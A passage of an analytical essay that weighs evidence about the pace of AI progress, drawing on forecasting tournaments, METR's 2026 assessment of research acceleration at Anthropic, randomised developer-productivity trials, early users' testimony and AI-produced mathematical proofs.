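Metaculus avoided selection more fully by fixing the questions for its AI progress tournament in advance. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the results once 69 of the 111 questions had answers. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Across all the questions, they showed no sign of bias in either direction. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that have little to do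 with AI, so the overestimates are less informative than the underestimates.

Forecasters underestimated test scores on fixed lists of questions as well as in the famous cases, at least in the early 2020s, though by 2025 one well-informed group had mostly corrected this. It is not yet clear whether the tendency to overestimate job losses also appears on such lists, because few questions about jobs have been on them long enough to have answers. The 2022 tournament includes a question on how many people in rich countries will be in the labour force, and its answer is due in 2030.

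## Whether progress is speeding up

If AI progress has sped up, a forecaster who assumes the old pace will predict test scores that are too low. Showing that it has sped up requires a measure of AI ability that is rising faster than before and whose units mean the same thing at every level, just as one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at 10 degrees as at 30. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has such units, so nobody can strictly say that one model was a bigger leap than another.

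Whether progress is speeding up can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose the longest task an AI system can finish goes from one hour to two, four and eight hours in successive years. The gain in hours grows every year, but the rate of doubling stays constant at one a year. Counted in doublings, progress speeds up only if the doublings come closer together.

Percentages cause a different problem because they cannot rise above 100. In the invented example below, a model's ability grows steadily, and its odds of a right answer multiply by 2.7 each year.

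| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Gain in points | – | 7 | 15 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 7 |

Progress seems to speed up until year 4 and slow down after year 5. As scores approach 100%, researchers usually switch to a harder test that models do poorly on, and steady improvement then looks like acceleration again.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to get around this. It estimates the ability *C* of every model and the difficulty *D* of every benchmark together, using

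score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model doesn't have to take every test, because the tests it shares with other models are enough to place it on the scale. But an old benchmark and a new one are linked only through models that produced informative scores on both. A point near the top of the scale may also reflect different skills from a point near the bottom, so Lewis's objection still applies.

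Revenue is at least measured in a fixed unit. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. However, OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so growth in the total sped up partly because Anthropic became a larger share of it. For example, if one company with sales of 90 grows threefold a year and another with sales of 10 grows tenfold, their total grows 3.7-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, even though neither company's growth has sped up.

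Epoch AI tested for acceleration by fitting straight lines, lines with a bend and several curves to measures of AI progress. Three measures had sped up, but they mostly covered programming and mathematics, so the finding may not extend to other work.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from inside one company, Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to examine whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR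 called this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a ratio of 1.9 with October 2025 as the dividing date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scores for Anthropic's models therefore rose about twice as fast after that date as before it.

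The interval covers only statistical noise. The ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its analysis choices, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny lists two explanations METR offered for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, in which case 1.9 is too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.9 may be the better guide to real ability. A company catching up from behind would also show a steeper slope than the field as a whole.

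METR guessed that AI was causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, progress without AI's help would be 1.2 times as fast as before.

Readers cannot check this attribution. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could state its main conclusions about risk and disclose how far they depended on redacted material, but it wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. The published case is therefore weaker than the one METR saw, and outsiders have to trust METR's account of what the redacted evidence adds.

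### Why the newest models are hard to measure

Two weeks later, METR published results for publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Measurement was already difficult in March, when METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of software tasks that take a person about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a more than twelvefold range. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, that range covers over a year of progress, so a single new model could hardly reveal a change of pace.

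The interval was so wide because METR had few very long tasks, and the model could already do most of the tasks in the set. METR had also often guessed how long the longest tasks would take a person, because paying experts to spend a week on each is expensive.

Errors in the human times don't necessarily distort the trend. If every estimate is 2.3 times too high, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and other uncertainties, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though the horizons changed much more. One possible bias that remains untested is that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks look too short and distort the doubling time.

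A change in the doubling time can also mislead. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The time horizons of steadily improving models would grow quickly up to about 30 minutes, and then progress would seem to slow down.

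METR's November update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on test design, while models from a year before were "clearly below the bar". Two verbal grades a year apart show improvement, but they aren't enough to tell whether it is speeding up. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

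### What OpenAI and Anthropic count

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how often AI agents finish real research tasks that the company's staff give them. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied greatly with the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

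These tasks are better than those in most benchmarks because researchers needed the results. But two dates give only one rate of change, and showing acceleration requires at least two. The mix of tasks may also have changed. Suppose agents' success rates stayed at 79% on checks and 25% on inference coding. If checks went from a fifth of the work to three fifths, and inference coding made up the rest, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% even though the agents hadn't improved. If researchers handed over harder work as their confidence grew, the overall rate would understate the improvement.

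Models have also had much shorter time horizons on real tasks than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that models finish 80% of the time. Benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A fixed gap would not affect the growth rate, but Naam found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. Four months is a short period, but people who infer from benchmark scores that research is accelerating need to explain this comparison more than any other.

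In September, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI R&D work Claude leads. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the headline figure, and a Chinese article, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), describes the method. Anthropic extracted about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how far AI had automated it. "Leads" means that AI does most of the task from general instructions while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and about 26% in August. It collaborated or did more on over 90%, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

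The rise from 1% to 26% in six months may not show rapid acceleration, because its size depends on where Anthropic set the threshold for "leads". If many tasks were just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement would have moved them all above it. The same improvement a year earlier might have moved none of them. The figures are also uncertain because Claude graded Claude's contribution.

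Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if a line of code is worth as much as before, coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with the calculation, and the assumption is doubtful because AI may write longer code for the same job. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* post (September 2026) cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep up with such measures, since research has many other bottlenecks.

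### Compute, a single jump, or tuning

Anthropic's faster progress might just reflect faster growth in its computing power. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw the company's training compute data and was confident that this was not the explanation. If METR is right, the company's methods must have improved far more than twice as fast. Suppose effective compute normally grows twelvefold a year, fourfold from compute and threefold from efficiency. Doubling the pace would fit two years of growth into one, for a 144-fold increase. With compute still growing fourfold, efficiency would have to grow 36-fold instead of threefold, which is 3.3 times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

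*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes a similar calculation and gets 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Since researchers also need compute for experiments, and improvements get harder to find, she infers that AI must be making their labour about ten times as fast. She calls this estimate very uncertain. Someone who finds a tenfold speed-up implausible can instead conclude that AI caused less of the acceleration, or that the index overstates it.

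A new training method or a much larger model could produce a single jump that looks like acceleration for a year. If one index normally rises 15 points a year, a one-off gain of 14 brings that year's total to 29, almost double, but the next year's gain is 15 again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone can be read as showing a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule out this reading, because their scores kept climbing steeply afterwards. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. On that reading, progress has sped up by less than METR estimates, and forecasters should not expect another jump every year.

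Tuning to benchmarks is harder to rule out. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, and most of the scores behind METR's estimate come from such tasks. Developers who put more effort into this training would raise the index faster even if their models improved at the old rate on tasks that need judgement. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks are internal, so it is harder for outsiders to tell how closely its training resembles its tests. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and the weaker results on judgement and on real research tasks suggest that this limit matters.

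### What the companies have at stake

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its assessment. Anthropic had a reason to exaggerate its progress, because rapid progress impresses investors. It also had a reason to report a low figure, because its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause.

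In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was less certain in a private version of the report, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

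METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It has criticised the company before, in a May review which found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence and that the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one (METR, 2026). Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's finding therefore differed from what it had expected, but Anthropic still chose which data to share and which findings the public could read.

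## What early users' experience is worth as evidence

Outsiders cannot check most of what AI companies measure internally, so many judge AI's progress by what early users say. These reports are worth considering because early users try the newest systems, while many other people judge AI by a free or outdated version. Early users also test these systems on their own work, including work that no benchmark covers, and they notice a new ability within days, whereas experiments take months.

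The best-known recent appeal to early users' experience is *Something big is happening in AI* by Shumer (2026), the head of an AI start-up. He compared February 2026, when he was writing, with February 2020, when few people had noticed the coming pandemic. He wrote that people in technology were now describing what had already happened in their own jobs rather than making predictions, and were warning everyone else that they were next.

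### From programming to law and medicine

Shumer starts with his own work. He describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to find the app finished. The AI writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through it and fixes the faults it finds. A couple of months earlier, he still had to guide and correct the AI. He thinks most people have missed this change because the free versions are over a year behind the paid ones.

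He then argues that AI is a general substitute for mental work and improves at everything at once, so displaced workers will have no other desk job to retrain for. He concludes that what happened to programmers is about to happen in law, finance, medicine and other fields, citing AI developers' estimates of one to five years. He advises readers to start using the best models seriously before their colleagues do.

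Shumer's account of the app is testimony, but his claims about other fields are inferences. He extends his argument from programming to law by citing the managing partner of a large firm, who uses AI for hours every day and finds it significantly more capable every couple of months. This is useful evidence because the partner knows law. But Shumer hears from such partners because they have tried the tools and want his advice. He also has a lawyer friend who keeps finding reasons why AI won't work at his firm, which Shumer treats as reluctance. Anyone who counts the partner's opinion and discounts the friend's will conclude that AI is good at law, whether or not it is.

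Some users of the same tools disagree with him. In Quillette's *Keep Calm and Adapt*, Sean Welsh, a technology consultant in Brisbane, calls the new coding tools great and says he now spends less time coding. But he has not been able to walk away for four hours and return to a perfect app, because the AI still makes mistakes and does things he doesn't want.

Welsh mainly disputes the inference from software to other professions. Code is text, and a programmer can run it at once to see whether it works. Doctors, managers and mechanical engineers deal with a physical and social world, where results are slower and messier. Professionals also have to take responsibility for their decisions, in court if necessary.

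Even in software, Welsh adds, writing code is often not the hard part. In 2010 the health service in Queensland, Australia, introduced a payroll system for about 80,000 hospital workers. It eventually cost over 1.2 billion Australian dollars, against an original budget of 6 million. The computer could calculate wages, but the developers had not properly understood the rules on shifts, overtime and local exceptions, and had tested too little. Thousands of people received the wrong pay or none.

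Welsh's contrast is more convincing for medicine than for law and finance, where much of the work is reading and writing documents. Those fields do lack quick tests of whether work is correct, though, and gains from training on verifiable tasks carry over less reliably to such work. The payroll disaster shows that good code is not enough, but AI might also help developers find out what rules the code must follow.

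In a reply to Shumer published by Fortune, Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier (2026), of the pro-technology Abundance Institute, accept that AI can complete long, complex tasks at record speed, but they reject his comparison with a pandemic and his picture of a passive public. Shumer says a few hundred researchers are shaping the future, yet he builds whole apps from a few sentences that anyone could write. Chilson and Frazier also give examples of people who have benefited from AI, such as a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's life-threatening illness and find the right experts.

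This is a fair criticism of Shumer's tone, but it does not address his inference. A tool that lets anyone build an app could also reduce the demand for programmers. Chilson and Frazier chose only successes, so their examples have the same weakness as the law partner's story.

Shumer made one claim that can already be checked. He wrote that if AI "kind of works" at something today, it will almost certainly do it nearly perfectly in six months. Nine months later, as Hong reported, none of six newer models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on the organisation's own work. The models had improved a great deal since February, but less than Shumer predicted.

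### The first users of 2012 and 2016

Most of the first users in Markoff's 2012 article had built the systems they described. Richard Rashid, Microsoft's head of research, gave a lecture in China while a program displayed his words in English, then translated each sentence into Mandarin and spoke it in a simulation of his voice. The audience was stunned, but Rashid described the speech recognition as "still far from perfect". Google researchers had a network sort pictures into 20,000 categories, and it was right only 15.8% of the time, though this was 70% better than the best earlier system.

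These people had a stake in deep learning, but they accurately reported what had happened and gave error rates that specialists could check. The article's wider expectations were less accurate. Markoff was right that better pattern recognition would make surveillance by face recognition cheaper and more common, but machines that converse took about another decade. Self-driving cars took eight years to reach the public in one part of one city, and robots still lack the dexterity for much factory work. The first users' results were a poor guide to the order in which these advances would arrive, because nobody had yet seriously tried deep learning on most of these tasks.

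In *The Great A.I. Awakening*, Lewis-Kraus (2016) followed the Google team that rebuilt Translate around a neural network. Macduff Hughes, who ran Translate, thought the work might take three years, but the team finished in nine months. In an early test on English and French, the new system beat the old one by seven points on a standard measure of translation quality, on which researchers normally considered a two-point gain outstanding. Human raters found an improvement about as large as the old system's total gains over its lifetime, and Hughes stopped all work on the old system.

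People's conclusions from this depended on how close they were to the work. Mike Schuster, who led the project, was annoyed by a headline saying that Google's translations were now indistinguishable from a person's. He kept repeating that the translations were much better than before but not as good as a human's. His colleagues at Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group, were bolder and believed that a machine able to translate fluently would be on its way to becoming a general-purpose assistant.

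One engineer had built a network to judge artwork, then used it to steer a radio-controlled car. Lewis-Kraus reasoned that if networks were so easy to reuse, one that recognised cats could learn to read medical scans, and one that translated could search documents for lawyers. He listed radiologists, lorry drivers, economists, financial advisers, estate agents and programmers among the people whose jobs were at risk.

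Ten years later, Schuster's modest claim has held up. So has the hope at Google Brain, since Google's translation research produced the transformer the year after his claim, and the transformer became the basis of general-purpose assistants. But the United States has about 10% more radiologists than it had then, and most of the other predicted job losses have not happened either. Programming, which Lewis-Kraus had mentioned last, was the first field AI transformed, as both Shumer and Welsh say.

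His article also gives reason for caution. The team grew from a few people to more than a hundred, ran hundreds of experiments and depended on chips that Google had designed for neural networks. Users saw Translate improve overnight, but the staff knew how much work it had taken, and someone would have to do comparable work in the next field.

### Who tries a new technology first

The usual name for early users, "early adopters," comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers's 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations*. Rogers sorted people by how long they took to adopt an innovation, using the average time and the standard deviation, a measure of spread.

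| Category | Time of adoption | Share of adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Innovators | More than two standard deviations before the average | 2.5% |
| Early adopters | One to two before | 13.5% |
| Early majority | Up to one before | 34% |
| Late majority | Up to one after | 34% |
| Laggards | More than one after | 16% |

Rogers found that innovators like risk, can afford to lose money on a failure and understand complicated technology. He found that early adopters are often the people others ask for advice, so their opinions reach more people. By 2025, 40% of American employees were using AI at work, so just using it no longer makes someone an early user. But people who handed whole projects to it, as Shumer does, were probably still early in February 2026.

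For several reasons, early users' results differ from what later users can expect. People whose work suits a tool adopt it first, and programmers with new apps to build had work that suited AI unusually well. People who enjoy a tool put up with its faults and spend more time learning to use it. Many early users also have a stake in the tool's success. Shumer's company sells AI writing tools, and his essay invites readers to follow him for advice on new models.

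Early users' reports are still evidence, but how much each one should count depends on who makes it. Suppose AI is either very useful to lawyers or only slightly useful. To use invented probabilities, an enthusiast might report a large gain 90% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second. The enthusiast's report would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises a 20% probability that AI is very useful to 27%. A lawyer who dislikes new technology might report a large gain 50% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second. That report would have a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the same 20% to 71%. So a report from one convert in Rogers's late majority can be stronger evidence than reports from several enthusiasts, especially if the enthusiasts all know each other.

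### Sixteen developers and a coin toss

Unlike a report that AI finished a task, a user's report of working faster compares the time the work took with the time it would have taken without AI, and the user has experienced only the first. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with a randomised trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

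The researchers recruited 16 experienced programmers who had contributed to large public software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers in effect tossed a coin to decide whether the programmer could use AI. When it was allowed, most used a code editor called Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models at the time.

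| Who estimated | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecasting | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecasting | 38% less |
| The programmers, before the work | 24% less |
| The programmers, after the work | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the programmers believed they had needed 80 minutes with it, but they had needed 119. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%, but the error in the programmers' estimates is too large to explain by chance. The outside experts' estimates were even less accurate, so people who distrust early users can't simply rely on experts who are further from the work.

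The programmers could tell long tasks from short ones but misjudged the difference AI made. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing instructions, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on this.

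Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to all programming. The programmers in their study knew their projects so well that AI could add little, and the projects were large, old and had many unwritten rules. The researchers thought AI might considerably speed up work on small new projects. Shumer builds new apps, so he could be right about his own work even if the programmers in the study were wrong about theirs.

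### The tasks that developers kept back

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with better AI tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial had met an unexpected difficulty because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even when they were paid and had to do so for only half their tasks.

The trial had 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and METR estimated that AI now reduced their time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, it estimated a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero. The returning programmers' result suggests that the tools had improved since early 2025, but it is weak evidence of how much.

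METR thinks both estimates are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had withheld some tasks from the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Others submitted tasks but were less likely to finish them if the coin toss ruled out AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do the unpleasant tasks.

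An invented example shows how much this can matter. A programmer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI saves 10% of the time on half of them and 60% on the other half, so the true average saving is 35%. The programmer keeps back 40 of the tasks on which AI helps most. The trial then contains 50 tasks with a small saving and ten with a large one, and the average saving is

(50 × 10% + 10 × 60%) / 60 ≈ 18%

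If the same programmer writes an essay about the tasks for which AI is most useful, it will report a 60% saving. The trial understates the saving and the essay overstates it because the programmer chose which tasks went into each. METR doesn't know how many tasks its participants kept back, though it thinks they were a minority.

Users in the first trial overestimated what AI did for them, and the second trial was missing some of the users with the most to gain. METR itself had to rely mainly on what participants told it when it judged that programmers were probably getting more speed from AI in early 2026 than a year before.

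One way around the problem is to let everyone use AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR assigned all participants the same task, making a program run faster in eight hours, and randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But this was a pilot with a single task, and because it compared two models, it can't show how much either one helps compared with working without AI.

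### More work, or more valuable work

Even someone who measures their time perfectly can overstate what AI does for them, because they start doing different work. METR (2026) illustrates this with a software engineer who works eight hours a day, split equally between writing documents and code. A document takes an hour with or without AI. A piece of code takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer used to produce 4 documents and 0.8 pieces of code a day, and now produces 4 of each. Suppose the value of a day's work is the square root of documents × code, so that neither is worth much without the other.

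| What is compared | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed for the old day's work, without and with AI | 8 hours / 4.8 hours | 1.67 times |
| Value of a day's work, with and without AI | √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) | 2.24 times |
| Time needed for the new day's work, without and with AI | 24 hours / 8 hours | 3 times |

The engineer can truthfully say that today's work would have taken three times as long without AI, but that figure overstates the benefit because nobody would have spent 20 hours on those four pieces of code. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for something people do only because AI has made it quick. For example, a researcher might spend four hours building an attractive website that would once have taken three weeks, although the research hardly needed one.

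Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers, academics and company founders, how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. On one version of the value question, the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and respondents expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

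METR has reasons to think even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group. They know about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected for a common tendency to overestimate the gain, or they may have corrected too much. AI may also be less useful for their work.

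The sample was also far from typical. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views about AI were probably more likely to reply. People who used AI more reported larger gains, perhaps because practice makes AI more useful, or because people who find it useful use it more. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary for a month to keep their AI tools. That suggests they sincerely believe AI helps them, but METR considers it weak evidence of how much AI helps.

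### What a user is in a position to know

Users are good witnesses that AI can now do a particular task, because they know what they asked for and can inspect the result. If they know the field, they can also judge its quality. A single well-documented success refutes the claim that AI can't do something, but it doesn't show how often AI succeeds, so a user who also reports failures is much more helpful.

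A user's productivity figure depends on how the same period would have gone without AI, which the user can't observe. Claims about another profession require knowledge of that profession, and Shumer's success with apps gives him no special insight into diagnosis or litigation. Someone who has tried every model for two years knows how fast the models improved at their own work, but not whether the methods behind that improvement will keep working.

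Patel had recently come to expect superintelligence by 2030. A reader named Jim, who said he used AI at work every day, told him that "this is not what I am seeing at all" and asked whether Patel had a real job where he used it too.

Patel replied that he does use AI every day, and largely accepted what Jim had seen. He said current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that a system that can solve a Millennium Prize problem still can't edit his videos. He had argued for more than a year that models are less productive because they can't learn as people do. But his forecast depends on AI becoming good at AI research, where many results are easy to check. If that happens, he expects as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which would remove the weaknesses Jim sees at work.

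The answer is consistent, because most office workers would notice nothing until the improved models reached them. For the same reason, Jim's disappointment and Shumer's excitement about his apps are both weak evidence about whether Patel's forecast is right. AI researchers' experience bears on the forecast most directly, but many of them work for companies that stand to profit if Patel is right.

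## Whether success in mathematics previews the rest

Patel's main evidence comes from mathematics. Three years before he made his forecast, AI systems often got simple sums wrong. A week after he published it, an AI-written proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He expects AI to make similar progress in AI research soon, and in other skilled work after that. People drew a similar inference from image recognition in 2012, but both the success and the conclusion are much larger this time.

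### From addition to the Riemann hypothesis

In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt recalls that AI systems could not reliably add two numbers in 2023. In 2025, unreleased models at OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Those problems have known solutions, but in early 2026 models began to solve open problems from the long list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sceptics could still reply, as Patel notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), that perhaps nobody had tried these problems, or that a similar solution was already in the literature, but these objections became much harder to make after May.

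| 2026 | Problem | What the result settles |
|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture | Among *n* points in a plane, more pairs can be exactly one unit apart than Erdős had conjectured |
| September | Navier–Stokes equations | The equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time even from a smooth start, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid |
| October | Unique Games Conjecture | For many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can even slightly beat the standard approximations, unless every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve |
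| October | Local smoothing conjecture | There is a strict limit on how sharply waves can focus, which also settles how little room a needle needs to turn around, in every dimension |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | The number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value |

OpenAI announced the first four results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the Unique Games proof in *The Mathocalypse*, and OpenAI presented the local smoothing proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

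The amount of human help varied. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof built on an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. But most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report summarised by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

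Hardly anyone expected the proofs so soon. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year, and that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But Patel's summary overstates how quickly models had improved before then. He describes the models of 2024 as barely able to solve any problems from a school contest, though Google's Minerva had already solved half the contest problems in the MATH benchmark in 2022.

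### Why mathematics suits AI

Tao told a Harvard audience in November that mathematics is among the hardest subjects for people but "almost the easiest task for AI to do", as FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics* reports. If he is right, AI may have started with the profession that suited it best, and people who rank tasks by human difficulty will be wrong to conclude from the proofs that it has already mastered the easier ones.

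The main advantage of mathematics is that results can be checked easily and reliably. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, instead of an ordinary paper. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Without first having to understand the proof, volunteers confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved the standard, unaltered statement of the hypothesis, and that several independent checking programs accepted it.

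Reliability matters because AI can make so many attempts. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right and a checker wrongly accepts a share *f* of the bad ones. The share of accepted attempts that are right is then

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × f)

If *f* is 1%, only 9% of the accepted attempts are right, compared with all of them if *f* is zero. A faulty checker does even more harm in training, because the model is rewarded for the wrong attempts that it accepts.

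Lean itself needed repairs this year after people using AI found many bugs in its core and in other proof checkers, as Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche*. He responded by writing a checker with a formal proof of its reliability, and the volunteers used it on the Riemann proof. A Lean check also covers only the Lean version of a proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one.

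Mathematics has other advantages. Computers can generate unlimited practice problems, and models can combine methods from centuries of published work. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Mathematics also requires no laboratory, so a model can test an idea without waiting for a physical experiment. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, told Patel in an interview that models do well with a good feedback loop and struggle when a task is vague or requires a lot of discovery.

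### Patel's argument, step by step

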